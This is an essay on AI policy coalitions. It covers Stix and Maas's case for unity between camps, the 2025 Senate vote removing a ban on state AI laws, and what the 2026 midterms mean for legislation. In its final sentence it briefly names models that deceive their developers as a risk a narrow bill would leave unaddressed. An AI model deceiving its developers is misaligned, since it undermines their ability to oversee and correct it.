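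Stix and Maas suggest limits on surveillance, which one person might support to protect privacy today and another to prevent a regime from making its values permanent. They also suggest cooperation on military AI, disinformation, and rules for publishing research that others could misuse.

They use three historical cases to argue that unity helps:

- In 2003 the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley had a bitter public argument, which left outsiders with a caricature of the field and may have reduced its influence on policy.
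- In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety standards for recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. The meeting encouraged public debate and better-informed policy.
- In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists campaigned together against missile defences, which they thought would make nuclear deterrence less stable. They kept to concrete goals and built links with officials and Soviet scientists, and in 1972 the two superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

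Three selected cases can't show how often unity succeeds. The last two show that a united group can influence policy, but they are weak examples of people with conflicting reasons forming such a group. The biologists at Asilomar shared a profession and an interest in continuing their research, and the campaigners against missile defence shared a theory of deterrence.

Stix and Maas acknowledge several drawbacks to such an agreement. It is brittle, because nobody has worked out when the partners' interests will diverge, and it is a stopgap. By rushing to support one policy, the camps may cut short a debate that would have led them both to a better one. The proposal also depends on the assumptions that AI policy is urgent and the disagreement hard to resolve, which some people would dispute.

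### The fight over federal pre-emption

The best recent test came when Congress considered overriding, or pre-empting, the states' AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

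The opponents had little in common apart from wanting states to keep their powers.

| Opponents of the ban | Main reason | What might win them over |
|---|---|---|
| Forty attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors | States' power to protect their residents | Broad exemptions for state law |
| Child-safety groups | Harm to children from chatbots and social media | An exemption for child protection |
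| Musicians and other artists | AI copies of their voices and faces | An exemption for likenesses |
| Civil rights groups and trade unions | Discrimination, surveillance and job losses | Federal rules at least as strong |
| AI safety groups and Anthropic's Dario Amodei | Little oversight of frontier models | A federal law on frontier models |

This case closely fits Stix and Maas's conditions. Congress was in a hurry, the opponents were not going to settle their differences in time, and they all wanted senators to delete the same section of one bill. They didn't have to agree on whether hiring tools or superintelligence mattered more. They needed little agreement at all, since each group could object separately and still add to the overall opposition.

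The Senate was less united than the 99–1 vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the ban's chief sponsor there, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Two days earlier he had nearly saved it through a deal with Marsha Blackburn, whose state, Tennessee, had passed a law to protect musicians' voices. Their version would have lasted five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's likenesses, as long as these did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said this condition would make the exemptions almost worthless, and Blackburn withdrew her support. Better wording might have satisfied her and some of the child-safety groups, leaving the ban's other opponents without their support.

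Supporters of pre-emption have since tried similar exemptions. Congressional leaders considered adding a ban to the annual defence bill in late 2025 but dropped it. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order in which he set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money. He also told advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but leave child-safety rules alone.

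An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. In December 2026 Congress had still not overridden the state AI laws.

Blocking a law is much easier for such a coalition than writing one. When Amodei opposed the ban in *The New York Times* in June 2025, he called for a federal transparency standard for AI companies and said it could then replace state laws. People worried mainly about catastrophe might accept that trade, because one good national law on frontier models could be better than three state ones. A civil rights group would have much more to lose if the same law also overrode state rules on hiring and housing. Illinois has already made a small trade of this kind, since its frontier law may prevent cities from requiring bias audits.

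The coalition could avoid this split by agreeing in advance on a clause saying that federal law sets a minimum, that states may go further, and that a rule on frontier models overrides nothing outside its subject. This is specific enough to meet Stix and Maas's standard, and each group could support it for its own reasons. But companies want a federal law mainly to avoid dealing with fifty different sets of rules, so the coalition would be giving up its best bargaining chip, uniform national rules. Safety groups that expect superintelligence within a year or two would be the most tempted to trade it away.

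### The 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Two of these three issues had done best in Seismic's message tests a year earlier. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to put AI at the top of its agenda, hold hearings and issue subpoenas.

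In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the news site Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favour safety rules did well. These results are weak evidence of what voters think about AI, because a group's record in a landslide depends partly on which candidates it supported. The results may still affect legislators, who now have less reason to fear the industry's money.

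According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. If that is right, competition between the camps for political time will matter more than it has so far. They have had little to compete over while Congress has passed almost nothing on AI, but a committee drafting a bill that could pass has to decide which witnesses to hear and which sections to drop.

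The issues that candidates ran on don't lead directly to rules on frontier models. Voters who are angry about electricity bills may want fewer data centres, which could slow AI development without making any model safer. Parents may be satisfied with age checks on chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues warned of this outcome, and think that campaigners can prevent it only by deliberately connecting each everyday complaint to broader measures such as independent audits. A bill that covered only children and chatbots would probably attract the most votes, but it wouldn't help job applicants rejected by biased software or address models that deceive their developers.
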